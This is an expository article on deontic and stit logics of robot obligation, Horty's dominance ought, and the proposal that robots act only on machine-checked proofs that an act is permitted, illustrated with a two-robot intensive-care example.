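# Logics of Obligation and Action for Individual Robots, and Their Use in Preventing Harm

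## What does it mean to say that this robot ought to do something?

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, which are symbols that turn one sentence into another. For example, one operator turns "the valve is closed" into "it ought to be that the valve is closed". Rules of inference then determine what follows from such sentences. McNamara and Prakken, in an *Introduction* to the field, date its start as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, note that it is widely used in contract law, including software contracts, and apply it to self-driving cars.

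The rule "The valve ought to be closed" does not assign the task to anyone. In a plant with three robots and two technicians, the valve could stay open all night without any of the five having failed in a duty of its own. To hold one robot to the rule, a formula has to contain the robot's name, and the model used to interpret the formula has to represent what that robot can and cannot bring about at the time. The simplest deontic logic lacks both features. Most later work in this tradition on the duties of individual robots starts from a logic that has them, published by the American philosopher John Horty in 2001.

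### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic (SDL) has one new operator, O, where OA means "it ought to be that A". *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) presents SDL as three axiom schemas and two rules of inference.

- Axiom 1: every tautology of ordinary propositional logic.
- Axiom 2: O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If it ought to be that A implies B, and A ought to be, then B ought to be.
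- Axiom 3: OA → ¬O¬A. If A ought to be, then its opposite is not also something that ought to be.
- Modus ponens: from A and A → B, infer B.
- Necessitation: from a proof of A, infer OA.

Necessitation applies only to what one can prove without any factual assumption, so it makes logical truths obligatory, which is odd but harmless. It does not let one infer "the valve ought to be open" from "the valve is open", although it is easily misread that way.

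Permission and prohibition can be defined in terms of obligation. A is permissible when its negation is not obligatory (PA = ¬O¬A) and forbidden when its negation is obligatory (FA = O¬A). The usual semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go. Some worlds count as ideal, and OA is true when A is true in every ideal world. Axiom 3 then amounts to assuming that there is at least one ideal world. If there were none, OA and O¬A would both be trivially true.

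The temporal logics used to check hardware and software already have a necessity operator, □, but it cannot replace O because □A implies A. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Ethics* that if "ought" is read as □, a car does whatever it ought to do. Worse, □A and ¬A contradict each other, and everything follows from a contradiction, so one could never reason about what the car should do after a violation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*, Ernst Mally's 1926 system also had "if A is obligatory, then A" as a theorem, which Mally accepted reluctantly because he could find no fault in the premises. SDL avoids this problem because OA and ¬A can both be true.

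SDL does not represent who bears a duty. Let C stand for "the valve is closed". OC is true if the valve is closed in every ideal world, whether the robot, a technician or a spring closes it. Bringsjord and colleagues point out that the system has no agent in it, and no actions that an agent might perform. Rewording C as "the robot closes the valve" changes nothing, because C is still a single letter, and the axioms treat it exactly as they would treat "it is raining". Adding an agent's name to the operator is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a reading, "it is obligatory for Jones that", which is personal but not about action. For example, it may be obligatory for a robot that someone inspects its brakes every year, even though the robot only has to stand still during the inspection.

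### How the agent came back

The founding paper, von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951), was closer to action than most of what followed. It applied "permitted", "forbidden" and "obligatory" to acts, and called an act indifferent when both the act and its negation are permissible. In a smoking compartment, for example, one may smoke or not smoke. His later paper *Deontic Logics* restated substantially the same system with axioms about permission, including one that says at least one of A and ¬A is always permissible. But these acts were kinds of act, such as smoking, and the formulas had no term for the person who smokes.

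His successors mostly moved from acts to states of affairs. Bartha (2002), in a review of Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, gives two reasons. Ought-to-be sentences had a clear possible-worlds semantics, and "Arthur ought to visit his mother" looked equivalent to "it ought to be that Arthur visits his mother". If the two are equivalent, a separate logic of what agents ought to do is unnecessary.

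Meanwhile, a different group of logicians worked on the phrase "sees to it that". Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making it so that something is, or is not, the case. The first modern use Belnap finds is in a statement of duty, "Ought(Y sees to it that F(X, Y))", which Stig Kanger wrote without comment in 1957. According to Belnap, Brian Chellas gave the first explicit semantics in 1969. For Chellas, an agent sees to it that A when A is true at all the worlds under the agent's control, or responsive to its action. Belnap objects that nobody, either here or in a decade of work in the same style, made clear what the relation of control between worlds was supposed to be.

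Belnap also explains why it is useful for sentences about action to fit inside other sentences. Donald Davidson treated actions as events, which suits "Jones buttered the toast" but is much less help with "Jones refrained from buttering the toast", because, as Belnap puts it, "propositions and sentences have negations, but actions and events do not". A logic for preventing harm must be able to express refraining at least as much as doing. Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced their own sentence form in 1988 (Perloff 1991, *Stit and the language of agency*). They abbreviated "sees to it that" to "stit", and the name now covers the whole family of logics.

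### Moments, histories and choices

A stit model starts with a tree whose points are moments. A history is a complete branch of the tree, representing one full course the world might take, and Hₘ is the set of all histories that pass through moment m. Since the future is open at m, a sentence about it can be true on one history and false on another, so truth is always relative to a pair m/h, where h is a history through m. The set of histories through m on which A is true is written |A|ₘ. A is settled at m, now written □A, when it is true on all histories through m, and possible at m, written ◇A, when it is true on at least one.

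The logic represents an agent by how its choices divide the possible futures. For an agent α and a moment m, the set Choice(α, m) divides Hₘ into non-overlapping cells that together cover all of it, and each cell is a choice. By acting, the agent selects the cell in which the actual history will lie, but it cannot select a single history within that cell. Having such choices is enough to be an agent here, so a machine with two settings counts as one even if it has no beliefs or intentions.

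Suppose that at moment m a robot α can close a steam valve or leave it open. At the same moment, a technician β can enter the room or stay out. If she enters while the valve is open, the steam injures her. Four histories run through m, and each is assigned a number for its overall value, which takes any injury to her into account. Closing the valve has a value of 8 whether or not she enters. Leaving it open has a value of 0 if she enters and 6 if she does not.

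| | Technician enters | Technician stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot closes the valve (K₁) | h₁: 8 | h₂: 8 |
| Robot leaves it open (K₂) | h₃: 0 | h₄: 6 |

The rows are the robot's choices, K₁ = {h₁, h₂} and K₂ = {h₃, h₄}, and the columns are the technician's. A realistic model would have many histories in each box, since other events would follow the valve decision, but one per box is enough here.

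Choices must meet two conditions. First, an agent cannot choose now between two histories that divide only later. Second, the choices of different agents at the same moment must be independent, meaning that every combination of them contains at least one history. The table meets this second condition because no box is empty. If closing the valve also locked the door, the top left box would be empty, and it would be wrong to model her entering as a free choice made at the same time as the robot's.

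### Seeing to it, and refraining

An agent sees to it that A when its choice guarantees A, whatever else happens. The version of this that Horty uses in his theory of duty is the Chellas stit, or cstit, a name in honour of Chellas. In symbols, with Choice(α, m)(h) for the cell that contains h:

m/h ⊨ [α cstit: A] if and only if Choice(α, m)(h) ⊆ |A|ₘ.

Let C be "the valve is closed" and I be "the technician is injured". C is true on h₁ and h₂, and I is true only on h₃. On h₁ the robot sees to it that C, because C is true on both histories in K₁. It also sees to it that ¬I, because I is false on both. On h₄ the robot leaves the valve open and the technician happens to stay out. There ¬I is also true, but [α cstit: ¬I] is false, because the same choice by the robot could have led to h₃. Ordinary temporal logic can express that the technician is safe on h₄, but it has no operator for expressing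 that the robot did not see to it.

The robot also leaves some matters unsettled. Let E be "the technician enters". Neither [α cstit: E] nor [α cstit: ¬E] is true on any of the four histories. Seeing to it that ¬A is therefore stronger than not seeing to it that A.

The Chellas stit has one artificial feature. If the pipe is at full pressure on all four histories, then any choice at all "guarantees" it, and the robot counts as seeing to it that the pipe is at full pressure. The deliberative stit, dstit, removes such cases by adding a condition. A review of Horty and Belnap's *The deliberative stit* (1995) puts the two conditions in words: A is true on every history compatible with the agent's choice, and some other history through the moment has A false. So:

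m/h ⊨ [α dstit: A] if and only if Choice(α, m)(h) ⊆ |A|ₘ and |A|ₘ ≠ Hₘ.

In this sense, the robot can see to it that the valve is closed, but not that the pipe is at full pressure or that two and two make four.

Refraining comes from putting one stit inside another. The robot refrains from closing the valve when it sees to it that it does not see to it that the valve is closed:

[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: C]].

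This is true on h₃ and h₄, because the robot does not see to it that C on any history in K₂, but does on h₁ and h₂. The formula means that the robot does not see to it that C but could have. The robot does not make the technician enter either, but it never could, so it does not count as refraining from making her enter. The formula [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: E]] is therefore false everywhere, as one would want.

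With cstit in both places, the second half disappears and "refraining" means only not doing. *Session 10* (2019), a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives an example. A gambler's best possible history is the one on which she bets and wins. She can never guarantee a win, so it is true that it ought to be that she sees to it that she does not see to it that she wins. Read with cstit, the sentence means only that winning is beyond her control, not that she abstains from anything.

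Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give four sentences that a logic for cars has to distinguish: the car will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. The operators above can express the first three. For the valve, "will" is C on the history in question, "can" is ◇[α cstit: C], and "sees to it" is [α cstit: C]. Expressing "ought" also requires a way to compare choices.

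### Dominance, and the duty it yields

Each of the robot's choices can lead to two outcomes, depending on what the technician does, so ranking the choices takes more than comparing one outcome with another. Horty uses a rule from decision theory. One choice is better than another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and does better in at least one case.

The definition goes in steps. First, compare two sets of histories X and Y. Y is at least as good as X, written X ≤ Y, when no history in X has a higher value than any history in Y:

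X ≤ Y if and only if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for all h in X and all h′ in Y.

Next, collect the background states. State(α, m) is the set of combinations of choices open to all agents other than α. For the robot there are two, "enters" and "stays out". Then compare the robot's choices within each state separately:

K ≤ K′ if and only if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every S in State(α, m).

K′ strictly dominates K, written K < K′, when K ≤ K′ holds but K′ ≤ K does not. A choice is optimal when no other choice strictly dominates it.

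In the valve example, the closed valve (K₁) gives 8 whether or not the technician enters. The open valve (K₂) gives 0 if she enters and 6 if she stays out. So K₂ < K₁, and K₁ is the only optimal choice.

The comparison needs to be made state by state, although these numbers don't show why, since 8 is better than any outcome of K₂. Suppose instead that closing the valve were worth 4 if she enters and 8 if she stays out. The worst result of closing (4) would then be below the best result of leaving the valve open (6), so comparing the two actions without separating the states would give no verdict. Closing is still better in each state, by 4 to 0 if she enters and by 8 to 6 if she stays out. A paper from Ruhr University Bochum makes the same point with a student who may study or slack while an administrator picks a hard or an easy examiner. A student who slacks and gets the easy examiner does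 better than one who studies and gets the hard one, but studying is better with either examiner.

Horty's dominance ought, written with a circled dot, makes a duty out of what all the optimal choices have in common:

m/h ⊨ ⊙[α cstit: A] if and only if K ⊆ |A|ₘ for every optimal choice K of α at m.

An agent α ought to see to it that A when every undominated choice it has guarantees A. The robot's only undominated choice is K₁, which guarantees C, so ⊙[α cstit: C] is true: this robot ought to see to it that the valve is closed. K₁ also guarantees ¬I, so the robot ought to see to it that the technician is not injured. ⊙[α cstit: C] has the same truth value on every history through m, including h₃, where the robot leaves the valve open and the technician walks in. The robot violates its duty on h₃, because ⊙[α cstit: C] is true there and [α cstit: C] is false.

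This wording assumes that the robot has finitely many choices. With infinitely many, there may be no optimal one. For example, if a robot could close the valve at any speed below some limit, and faster were always better, there would be a better option than any speed it picked. In Bartha's account of Horty's more general idea, α ought to see to it that A, roughly, when an action that guarantees A dominates every action that does not. Under this version, the robot ought to exceed half the limit even though it has no best speed. The two versions agree when there are finitely many choices.

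The dominance ought keeps the axioms of SDL. If the robot ought to see to it that A and ought to see to it that B, it ought to see to it that A and B. It never has both a duty to see to it that A and a duty to see to it that ¬A. The dominance ought also adds the principle that an agent can always do what it ought to do. With finitely many choices, at least one is optimal, so ⊙[α cstit: A] implies ◇[α cstit: A]. SDL cannot state this principle because it cannot express what an agent is able to do. Murakami axiomatised the full logic of the dominance ought in 2004.

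Like SDL, it also has the odd result that whatever is settled counts as something the robot ought to see to, because every choice guarantees it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) explain that the ought uses cstit rather than dstit because the resulting logic is simpler. Anyone who wants to exclude these empty duties can put a dstit inside the cstit. For example, ⊙[α cstit: [α dstit: C]] requires the robot to close a valve that might otherwise have stayed open.

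### What the robot may do and must not do

Permission and prohibition follow the pattern of SDL, but are relative to an agent. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, define permission as the dual of the agent's obligation, so that A is permissible for α when α has no duty to see to it that ¬A. They read this as "agent i is permitted to see to it that" A, which is stronger than the definition supports. In the valve example the robot has no duty to keep the technician out, so on this definition it is "permitted to see to it" that she enters, even though it has no power to do so. The formula means only that some optimal choice does not rule out A. Expressing that the robot may itself bring A about requires a stit inside the ought, and the same distinction applies to prohibition.

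| In words | Formula | What it requires of α's optimal choices |
|---|---|---|
| α ought to see to it that A | ⊙[α cstit: A] | all guarantee A |
| A is forbidden for α | ⊙[α cstit: ¬A] | all guarantee ¬A |
| A is permissible for α | ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A] | at least one leaves A possible |
| α may see to it that A | ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]] | at least one guarantees A |
| α must not see to it that A | ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: A]] | none guarantees A |

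The two kinds of prohibition coincide for closing and opening the valve, since each choice determines whether the valve is open or closed. They differ for injury. "The robot must not see to it that the technician is injured" is true at m, but only because no choice of the robot's guarantees an injury. Even if the robot leaves the valve open, she might stay out. The robot therefore satisfies this prohibition whatever it does, including on h₃, where the steam injures her. The stronger formula, ⊙[α cstit: ¬I], requires a choice that rules the injury out, so leaving the valve open violates it. A code of rules in the weaker form would still let the robot risk harm, as long as it did not make harm certain. The English sentence "a robot must not injure a person" could mean either, so whoever formalises it has to choose.

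### What ought to be, and what the robot ought to do

Nothing so far has required a special kind of ought. The operator O could be moved into the tree and applied to sentences about action. The ideal histories at m would be those with the highest value, and OA would be true when A is true on all of them. "α ought to see to it that A" then becomes "it ought to be that α sees to it that A", or O[α cstit: A]. This is Kanger's form of 1957. Ruhr University Bochum and Bringsjord and colleagues both connect it with the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. It gives the right result for the valve. The best histories are h₁ and h₂, each with a value of 8, and the robot closes the valve on both, so O[α cstit: C] is true.

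The proposal is better than it first looks because it can distinguish two senses of a sentence such as "Albert ought to win the medal", which can mean that he deserves it or that he had better train hard. An old worry was that it would confuse them. In a stit model, the first sense is Ow, which is true if he wins on the best history. The second is O[α cstit: w], which is false if winning is not in his power. Belnap's formalism already lets an ought-to-be statement include the agent.

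Now suppose that leaving the valve open is worth 10 when the technician stays out, perhaps because the plant runs at full output. Everything else stays the same.

| | Technician enters | Technician stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot closes the valve (K₁) | h₁: 8 | h₂: 8 |
| Robot leaves it open (K₂) | h₃: 0 | h₄: 10 |

The single best history is now h₄, on which the valve is open because the robot leaves it open. So O¬C is true, and it also ought to be that the robot sees to it that the valve stays open (O[α cstit: ¬C]). If that is what "the robot ought to leave it open" means, then the robot has a duty to make a choice that may scald someone, to get an outcome that depends on her staying away.

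Under the dominance ought, by contrast, the robot may either close the valve or leave it open. If she enters, closed is better, 8 against 0. If she stays out, open is better, 10 against 8. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal. A duty would have to be something that K₁ and K₂ both guarantee, and since together they cover every history, they both guarantee only what is already settled. Therefore ⊙[α cstit: C] and ⊙[α cstit: ¬C] are both false.

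Horty rejects the identification for this reason. His own version, as Bartha retells it, is a bet of five dollars, double or nothing, on a coin toss. On the best history you bet and win, but few people would conclude that you are obliged to bet. According to the publisher's summary of Horty (2001), *Agency and deontic logic*, the assumption that what an agent ought to do is what it ought to be that the agent does can be formulated precisely "and shown to be mistaken".

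The ought-to-be reading goes wrong because it takes account of only the best history. If the injury were worth minus one million instead of 0, O[α cstit: ¬C] would still be true, because h₄ would still be the best history. It would also be true if the technician came in on ninety-nine days out of a hundred. Bartha finds it "doubly strange" that the conclusion should follow whatever the probabilities are. An agent can't choose a single history, only a cell with all the good and bad histories in it. An operator that ignores every outcome but the best is therefore very poorly suited to a logic meant to keep machines from doing harm.

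Bartha objects to the gambling example, but the objection doesn't apply to the valve example. Horty gives each history a single value, the same for everybody, but winning ten dollars is best only for the gambler. If the bookmaker's loss counts equally, all the outcomes have the same value and the example no longer works. Bartha thinks a different story would repair it, such as a decision whether to allow research that might bring cheap energy or a nuclear disaster. The numbers in the valve example are already overall values, with the technician's injury included in the 0, so its conclusion still holds.

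The idea that agency belongs inside the clause governed by "ought", called the prejacent, is still debated. Skibra (2022), in *Ought and agency*, discusses it as an account of English under the name "Agency-in-the-Prejacent". That debate is about what the word means in speech, but a robot's designer has to pick one of the two readings because the robot ought to do different things at the valve under each.

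### How much the dominance ought can carry

Horty's ought avoids the bad duty, but in the changed example it does not produce a good duty to close the valve, and would not even if the injury were worth minus one million. By von Wright's definition, closing the valve is an indifferent act, like smoking in the smoking compartment, which is a strange way to describe it when someone may be about to come in. The theory yields no duty here because it assumes so little and does not include probabilities. If a designer knew that the technician enters with probability p, leaving the valve open would have an expected value of 10(1 − p), and closing it would be better whenever p is above one in five. A designer who did not know p could still choose by the worst case and close the valve, because 8 is better than 0. Both approaches add substantive assumptions to the theory. Any sensible rule of choice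 will accept dominance, so the duties it yields are few and hard to dispute.

They are hard to dispute if the other agents' choices are independent of the robot's. Work from Ruhr University Bochum uses an example from Horty in which this condition fails. A student values passing without work at 6, passing after work at 4, failing without work at 2 and failing after work at 0. If "pass" and "fail" are treated as the background states, slacking has the higher value in both. The reasoning is plainly bad, because studying makes passing likely. With a chance of passing of 0.8 for those who study and 0.1 for those who do not, the expected values are 3.2 for studying and 2.4 for slacking. Horty guards against this by admitting only the simultaneous choices of other agents as states. In the plant, this safeguard depends on an accurate model. If the technician comes in because she hears steam escaping,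 her entering is a result of the robot's choice, and a table that lists it as an independent column is wrong before any logic is applied.

The same restriction has a drawback. States are choices of agents, so a hazard that nobody chooses does not count as a state. Take the version in which closing the valve is worth 4 or 8 and leaving it open is worth 0 or 6, and suppose that a surge of pressure, not a technician, determines which column is actual. With no other agent there are no columns, only two rows whose values overlap. Closing no longer dominates, so the duty to close the valve disappears, although the four numbers are the same. A modeller who notices the problem can easily restore the duty by giving the surge its own partition of the histories, as if it were an agent.

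Despite this, the dominance ought has become the usual starting point. Lyon and van Berkel describe it as the most extensively studied of the deontic stit logics. Horty extended it to duties that hold only under a condition and to duties of groups. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use it for cars under the name dominance act utilitarianism (DAU), "utilitarian" because the duties come from the values of histories. Someone has to assign those values before any formula is true or false, because the logic does not supply them. In the valve example, changing one value from 6 to 10 removed the robot's duty to close the valve, and with it the duty to keep the technician from injury. Choosing between 6 and 10 requires a judgement about steam, output and people.

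## Can a robot be made to act only on a proof that the act is permitted?

A logic that can state a robot's duties could also be used to restrict its actions. Before each act, a program would look for a proof that the act is permissible, and the robot would go ahead only if the program found one. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute proposed this in 2005 and 2006, using Horty's dominance ought as the logic. They were replying to pessimists such as the computer scientist Bill Joy, who they said believed that nobody can make sure powerful robots will behave ethically.

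In the slides *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) sets out the proposal in four steps. Human overseers choose an ethical theory, or a set of principles and rules. Someone formalises that choice in a deontic logic. Programmers mechanise the logic by writing software that can construct and check proofs in it. The robot may then perform an act only if the software can prove the act permissible, and every proof must be expressible in plain English.

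Because the prover needs more than the code of rules, Bringsjord and colleagues add general truths about time, events and agents (for example, that "later than" is transitive) and facts about the robot's workplace, such as the hospital's floor plan. They don't favor any ethical theory. Overseers could even combine theories, using a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and a strict duty-based rule for mercy killing.

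They argue for proof mainly by comparing it with testing. A robot that has passed every trial can still fail the next one, whereas a proof rules out failure wherever its premises are true. They put it more bluntly in their slides: "Enumerative induction will get us killed." The strength of this argument depends on the premises, and their own example is useful for examining them.

### Turning Horty's logic into rules of proof

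Horty defined the dominance ought through histories and their values, but a program that searches for proofs needs axioms and rules of inference. Murakami's 2004 system provides them. The system is sound (everything it proves is true in all of Horty's models) and complete (it proves everything that is true in all of them). It is also decidable, which means an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a theorem.

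Because the system is complete, it proves the principles familiar from Horty's models, such as that an agent can do what it ought to do and never has directly opposed duties. It also proves the following two principles, where α and β are different agents.

- (◇[α cstit: A] ∧ ◇[β cstit: B]) → ◇([α cstit: A] ∧ [β cstit: B]). If one robot can keep a ventilator running and another can deliver a drug, both can happen together.
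- ⊙[α cstit: A] → □⊙[α cstit: A]. A duty that holds on one history through a moment holds on all of them.

Lyon and van Berkel use a simpler kind of model, which has no values. A model contains the points at a single moment, each of which is one way things might go. It divides these points into each agent's choices and marks the points that are optimal for each agent. Every agent has at least one optimal point, and if one point in an agent's choice is optimal for that agent, so are all the others in that choice. An agent ought to see to it that A when A is true at all its optimal points. They had shown in 2019 how to turn Horty's models into equivalent models of this kind.

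In the steam valve example, someone had to decide whether an outcome was worth 6 or 10, and the duty followed from that value. Here outcomes have no values, so the overseers write the duties directly into the code. They still have to make the same judgement about risk and output, but they make it when they choose the rules.

Arkoudas and his colleagues encoded Horty's logic in Athena, a system for writing and checking proofs on a computer. *The Athena Interactive Theorem Prover* describes Athena as a prover for first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", with proofs that read much like those written with pencil and paper. During a proof, Athena maintains an "assumption base" of every fact known at that point.

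First-order logic has no operator for "ought", so an encoding has to treat deontic formulas as objects that the prover can reason about. Bringsjord and colleagues describe a simplified way to do this with any standard prover. "Ought" and "not" become functions that build longer formulas out of shorter ones, and a predicate T picks out the formulas that are theorems. The sentence "R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end" becomes T(o(r1, n(term))). They also insist on natural deduction, in which a proof makes suppositions and later discharges them, as a mathematician would. Many automatic provers instead use resolution, which produces proofs that hardly anyone can read, and an overseer has to be able to read the proof to check the robot's reasons.

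### Two robots in intensive care

The example, from 2006, is set in a hospital in 2020. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and should come off it gradually as her strength returns. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain, and whose pain medication is very expensive.

Two acts are in question. "Term" is ending H1's life support without human authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. "Delay" is holding back H2's medication to save the hospital money. Four codes assign duties concerning these acts. (The letter O is now the name of a code and has nothing to do with the operator of SDL.)

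| Code | Formula | Duties it creates |
|---|---|---|
| J | J → ⊙[R1 cstit: term] | R1 must end life support |
| J* | (J* → J) ∧ (J* → ⊙[R2 cstit: delay]) | the duty in J, and R2 must hold back the medication |
| O | O → ⊙[R2 cstit: ¬delay] | R2 must not hold back the medication |
| O* | (O* → O) ∧ (O* → ⊙[R1 cstit: ¬term]) | the duty in O, and R1 must not end life support |

J is a harsh utilitarian code, and O is closer to common sense. The paper's English version of J* assigns the duty to delay to R1, but the duty concerns R2's patient, and the formula assigns it to R2.

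The outcomes are graded from (+!!), the best, to (−!!), the worst. The grades are not numbers because numbers might suggest that the grading has to be utilitarian.

| | R2 delivers the medication | R2 holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| R1 keeps life support on | (+!!) | (−) |
| R1 ends life support | (−!) | (−!!) |

Each box stands for a rule. The top left one is ([R1 cstit: ¬term] ∧ [R2 cstit: ¬delay]) → (+!!).

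The proof needs one more premise, which the authors call natural and key: the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations. For either robot R and any A,

⊙[R cstit: ⊙[R cstit: A]] → [R cstit: A].

In words, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that A, then it does see to it that A.

The prover then checks, for each of the four codes, whether (+!!) follows if that code is in force. It follows for O* but not for J, J* or O. The proof for O* is as follows.

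1. Suppose that O* is in force. Then O is in force too, and R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end.
2. By O, R2 ought to see to it that the medication is not delayed.
3. By the premise about stringent obligations, each robot does what it ought to do.
4. By the rule in the top left box, the outcome is (+!!).

J and J* fail because they direct R1 to end life support. O fails because it gives R2 a good duty but gives R1 none, so R1 could comply with O and still end H1's life for her organs.

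Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best result can come about only if O* is in force. The queries support the slightly weaker claim that, of the four codes, only O* guarantees the best result. Under O, R1 might leave life support on anyway, and the patients would then be just as well off.

### What the proof assumes about the robots

"Stringent" suggests a special, severe class of duties, and the authors mean it that way. In their illustration, you may have a duty to arrive at a meeting on time, but your duty is more demanding if you have a duty to see to it that you have that duty. Horty's logic does not contain this distinction, because a dominance ought holds at a whole moment. If R1 ought to keep life support on, this remains true whatever R1 chooses, which means that every choice R1 has, including the optimal ones, guarantees it. By definition, R1 then ought to see to it that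 it ought to keep life support on. The converse holds as well, because at least one choice is optimal:

⊙[R cstit: ⊙[R cstit: A]] ↔ ⊙[R cstit: A].

Every duty is therefore stringent, and the premise reduces to ⊙[R cstit: A] → [R cstit: A], which means that the robots do everything they ought to do.

It is not a theorem of the logic that an agent who has a duty and can fulfil it does so. Lyon and van Berkel give the example of Jade, who is cycling to her office in London. She has a duty to ride on the left and can do so, but she sees to it that she does not. The formula that describes her is true in some models, as it should be, because a logic of duty that ruled out violations could not be used to discuss them.

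Bringsjord and colleagues leave the provability of the premise to human oversight and an interactive reasoning system. They remark that the premise has the same form as a well-known theorem of modal logic, that what is possibly necessary is necessary (◇□P → □P). The comparison fails because the theorem goes from one claim of necessity to another. Its counterpart for duties would go from a duty about a duty to a plain duty, not to an act.

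A designer also could not add the premise to the logic as an axiom. Axioms and duties both hold on every history, so if R1 ought to keep life support on, it would do so on every history and could not end it. In general, ⊙[α cstit: A] would imply □A, so anything an agent ought to bring about would be inevitable. The premise makes sense only as an assumption about the one history that actually unfolds, which makes it a factual prediction about two machines.

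The proof shows that the best outcome follows if both robots obey O*, and that O omits a duty R1 should have. This is useful because an omission that anyone can see with two robots and two acts might go unnoticed in a code with hundreds of rules. The proof establishes nothing about the machines. R1's software might derive the right duty and its controller might fail to carry it out. R1 might also stop the ventilator in a way that its designers never classified as "term", for example by pulling out a cable as it turns round. In the published version of their 2006 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues write, "We've successfully implemented and demonstrated this approach", but what they implemented for this example was the logic, in a prover.

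This weakens the argument against testing. The conclusion is no more certain than the prediction that the robots will comply. Evidence for that prediction has to come either from trials, which rely on the induction the authors distrust, or from a separate proof about the robots' control software, which the example does not contain. Bringsjord later took up this problem with Govindarajulu in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, where they argue that ethical control will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless engineers build it into the robot's operating system. On that view, designers cannot simply assume that robots will comply.

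The grades are another input that the logic does not check. A robot might perform "term" because five people are waiting for organs, but those people appear in none of the formulas. If the overseers had swapped the best and worst grades, the same four queries would have selected J*.

### The same result from another prover

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, reran the example with their own tools. They replaced Horty's logic with SDL, relying on a claim that the two are not essentially different. That claim is hard to accept in general, because SDL cannot express what a robot is able to do. But nothing in the hospital codes concerns ability, so the replacement causes no problem here. In the SDL version, the robots' names appear only inside labels such as "act(ag1, term)", which are single propositional letters in the axioms.

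In *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015) translate SDL into a description logic, a kind of logic designed for classifying things, for which fast provers already exist. They then use a prover called Hyper to look for a contradiction among the codes, the outcome rules, the assumption that O* is in force, and the assumption that the best outcome is missing from at least one ideal world. Hyper shows that no model satisfies all of these, so under O* every ideal world has the best outcome. Further tests show that J, J* and O are not enough to guarantee this. For O*, Hyper took 2.596 seconds and Pellet, a reasoner built for description logics, took 2.548.

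This version has no premise about stringent obligations, but its semantics still assumes compliance. The query concerns only ideal worlds, which are defined as worlds where everything that ought to be the case is the case. It does not establish whether the actual ward is such a world. So two groups using different logics and different provers agree about the codes, but neither result is evidence of how a machine will behave.

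Furbach and colleagues also point out that, before relying on a code, a designer can use Hyper to check whether its rules are consistent with one another and whether a new rule adds anything to them. For the second check, the designer adds the negation of the new rule to the code. If the result is inconsistent, the new rule already followed from the existing ones.

### Acting on a proof at the bedside

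The four queries test what happens if a code is in force, but not the gate itself, the rule that a robot acts only on a proof of permission. Applying the gate to R1 gives a different result under each code. Under O*, R1 can prove that keeping life support on is permissible, because it is a duty and the logic excludes opposed duties. Under J, R1 can prove by the same reasoning that ending life support is permissible, so the gate lets it kill the patient. No rule in O concerns R1, so under O it can't prove that either course is permissible. A strict gate would then block both, although life support has to be either on or off.

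If the automatic methods reach no verdict, Bringsjord and colleagues have the robot suspend its behaviour while a team of humans works out the answer. This is harmless for R1, since life support stays on in the meantime, but for R2 it means not delivering the medication, which is what "delay" means. Because doing nothing is also an act with consequences, a designer would have to choose a default for each robot and show beforehand that it is permissible.

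The method may often need human help. Bringsjord says in his slides that it requires an interactive system with human assistance, because "machines are such dim reasoners." He then claims that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot do ethical reasoning. If he is right, better provers would not remove the need for human help, and the proposal is less automatic than the slogan of a robot that acts only on proofs suggests.

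Contradictory premises would cause more serious trouble. Everything follows from a contradiction, including the statement that any given act is permissible. If the premises include one sensor's report that H1 is breathing unaided and another's that she is not, the gate will allow any act. Such conflicts are normal when robots rely on one another. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider an agent that has to solve an ethical problem using reports from many others, some of them second-hand. They expect inconsistency, so their agent has to adjudicate between the reports before it decides. A gate that depends on proof needs either such a filter or a logic in which contradictions do less damage.

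### Speed, and work that has no code

The authors name three threats to their method. One is that people will sometimes fail in their duties, leaving the robot in a situation that the 2006 version of the method did not provide for. Chisholm's paradox of 1963 shows how hard such situations are for SDL to handle.

Proof search may also be too slow, because the more a logic can express, the longer it takes to find proofs in it. The hospital codes are written without quantifiers ("every" or "some"), but even a simple ban on injuring people, as in Asimov's first law, needs them to cover every robot, every human and every injurious state of affairs. The group's later work uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, which *On automating the doctrine of double effect* describes as a typed modal logic with quantifiers. In 2006 the authors estimated that a code and all its background facts would contain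 no more than four million formulas, and thought that existing provers could handle that many fast enough once the domain was known.

Besides the difficulty of size, first-order logic in general has no algorithm that can determine in every case whether a proof exists. A robot that waits for a proof may therefore wait forever, and an observer could not tell a search that will never succeed from one that is about to.

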